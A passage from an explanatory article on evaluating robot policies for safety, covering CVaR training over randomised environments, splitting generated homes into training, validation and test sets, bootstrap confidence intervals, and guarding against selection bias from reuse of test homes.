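| Racetrack | 7.94% | 0.35% |

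The layer removed 92–97% of collisions on the held-out layouts and 87% on the main one, so its benefit did not depend on the main layout. However, the held-out layouts were easier, judging by the collision rates without the layer. Collision rates also measure only how often collisions happen, so they don't show how high the cost was in the worst episodes.

### CVaR training over randomised environments

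Robot developers often vary masses, friction and other conditions across training environments, a practice called domain randomisation. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) writes the usual objective of domain randomisation as the mean return over all these environments. The CVaR version trains only on the environments where the policy does worst. Finding them takes many runs, because the robot first has to run in every candidate environment.

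Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, avoid most of those runs by predicting which environments will be hard:

1. Draw a large pool of candidate environments, for example 64 times as many as the next update needs.
2. Predict the policy's loss in each one, using its results in earlier environments.
3. Select a batch of candidates with high predicted loss, run the policy in those, and update it.

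Choosing the worst 1 in 64 corresponds to α ≈ 0.016. Qu and colleagues found that environments selected from a large pool tend to cluster in one region, so they also reward variety within the batch. They note that an earlier version of the method also needed some randomly chosen environments, and that both generalisation and robustness suffered without the right mix. This is a good reason to worry that tail training on a fixed scene set may focus on a few similar scenes and neglect the rest.

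Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* that the predictions can also be out of date, because each policy update changes which environments are hardest. They prove an error bound for the older predictor that includes a term proportional to the size of the update. Their own predictor estimates the losses after the update, and they report better tail performance with it on simulated control tasks.

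Both papers consider mean training and CVaR training, but their loss measures poor task performance, not safety cost. They also average the loss within each environment before measuring the tail. The earlier policy, with a 10% chance of a cost of 20 in every home, would therefore seem to have a steady cost of 2 and no tail.

Neither paper settles whether CVaR training overfits scenes more than mean training does. It could overfit more because it relies on fewer scenes, which increases selection bias, or less because it prepares a policy for places where the hard scenes are more common. A direct test would train both kinds of policy on the same 50 homes, then on 200 and 1,600, and compare each policy's CVaR in its training homes with its CVaR in unseen ones. The policies should have similar CVaRs in the training homes, because otherwise a difference in caution could look like a difference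 in overfitting.

If a simulator can produce new scenes with little compute, a developer can avoid much of the problem by drawing new scenes throughout training. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, studied a simple linear control problem and found that drawing new systems at every training step gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set. Their result doesn't cover neural networks or CVaR.

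### Splitting the scenes

Suppose a developer generates 2,000 homes and divides them as follows:

| Set | Homes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,600 | Train the policies. At the end, rerun the chosen policy in 200 of these homes |
| Validation | 200 | Choose the algorithm, settings and stopping point |
| Test | 200 | Score the chosen policy |
| New kinds of home | 200 more, generated after training ends | Score the same policy with unfamiliar floor plans, furniture and lighting |

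Each home belongs to one set, along with all its starting positions, instructions and colour variants. If the developer split individual rollouts at random instead, nearly every test home would also be a training home.

Suppose the final policy has a CVaR of 4 in the training homes, 6 in the test homes and 11 in the new kinds of home. The rise from 4 to 6 estimates overfitting. The further rise to 11 comes from the change in the kind of home, and training in more homes of the original kind may not reduce it. Training on a wider range might, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that too much variation can make a robot overly cautious or imprecise. It recommends testing under normal conditions and under held-out physical settings, sensor conditions and delays.

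To estimate the uncertainty of a CVaR, an evaluator can draw 200 test homes at random with replacement, keep all the rollouts from each, and recalculate the CVaR. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a confidence interval. Drawing individual rollouts instead would count five runs in the same kitchen as independent evidence. If the home alone determined the cost, this would make the interval too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

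In Fan and colleagues' tests, 14.5% of π0.5's rollouts were successful but unsafe before training. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points if the 200 rollouts are treated as independent, but about 8 points if the ten tasks are treated as the sample, because two tasks account for most of the unsafe rollouts. The smaller error is adequate for a claim about these ten tasks, but a claim about new tasks needs the larger one. Fan and colleagues computed the intervals for their severity scores by resampling episodes, so those intervals don't cover new tasks either.

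Testing in more homes is usually more informative than running more rollouts per home. If 1% of homes contain a serious hazard, a test of 200 homes has a 13% chance of including none of them, and repeated runs in the same 200 homes don't reduce that chance. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used one rollout on each of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. It tested its local policies on the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them more precise. Under changed camera views, one version of its method succeeded on 71 tasks where the baseline failed, and failed on nine where the baseline succeeded. The tasks are variations of LIBERO's 40 originals, so a cautious analysis would resample the 40 originals rather than the 1,506 variations.

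Large tests are difficult to run on real robots. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested policies on a physical robot with held-out object placements. π0.5 scored 0.53 and the next-best policy 0.42, but three rounds of testing were too few to establish a significant difference.

**Report CVaR at several values of α.** *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that CVaR sometimes adds nothing to the mean. For costs, this happens when fewer than a fraction α of rollouts have any cost, as in the earlier model of rare failures. Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 in 5% of rollouts and another has a cost of 50 in 1%:

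| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 10 | 50 |

They differ only in the last row. But with 200 test homes, the tail at α = 0.01 covers the equivalent of two homes, so the evaluator should report that figure with its uncertainty interval or test in more homes.

The evaluator should limit how often developers use the test homes. If a developer scores 20 policies on them and keeps the best, the test homes have become validation homes and the selection bias returns. One remedy is to let the developer submit policies one at a time and reveal only whether each passes. Suppose the evaluator allows five attempts, stops at the first pass, and sets the threshold so that an unsafe policy has at most a 1% chance of passing. The total chance of approving an unsafe policy is then at most 5%,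 even if the developer changes the policy after each failure. Publishing scores for individual homes would break this guarantee, because the developer could fix the policy's behaviour in just those homes. After the fifth attempt, the evaluator should generate new test homes and can release the old ones for training.
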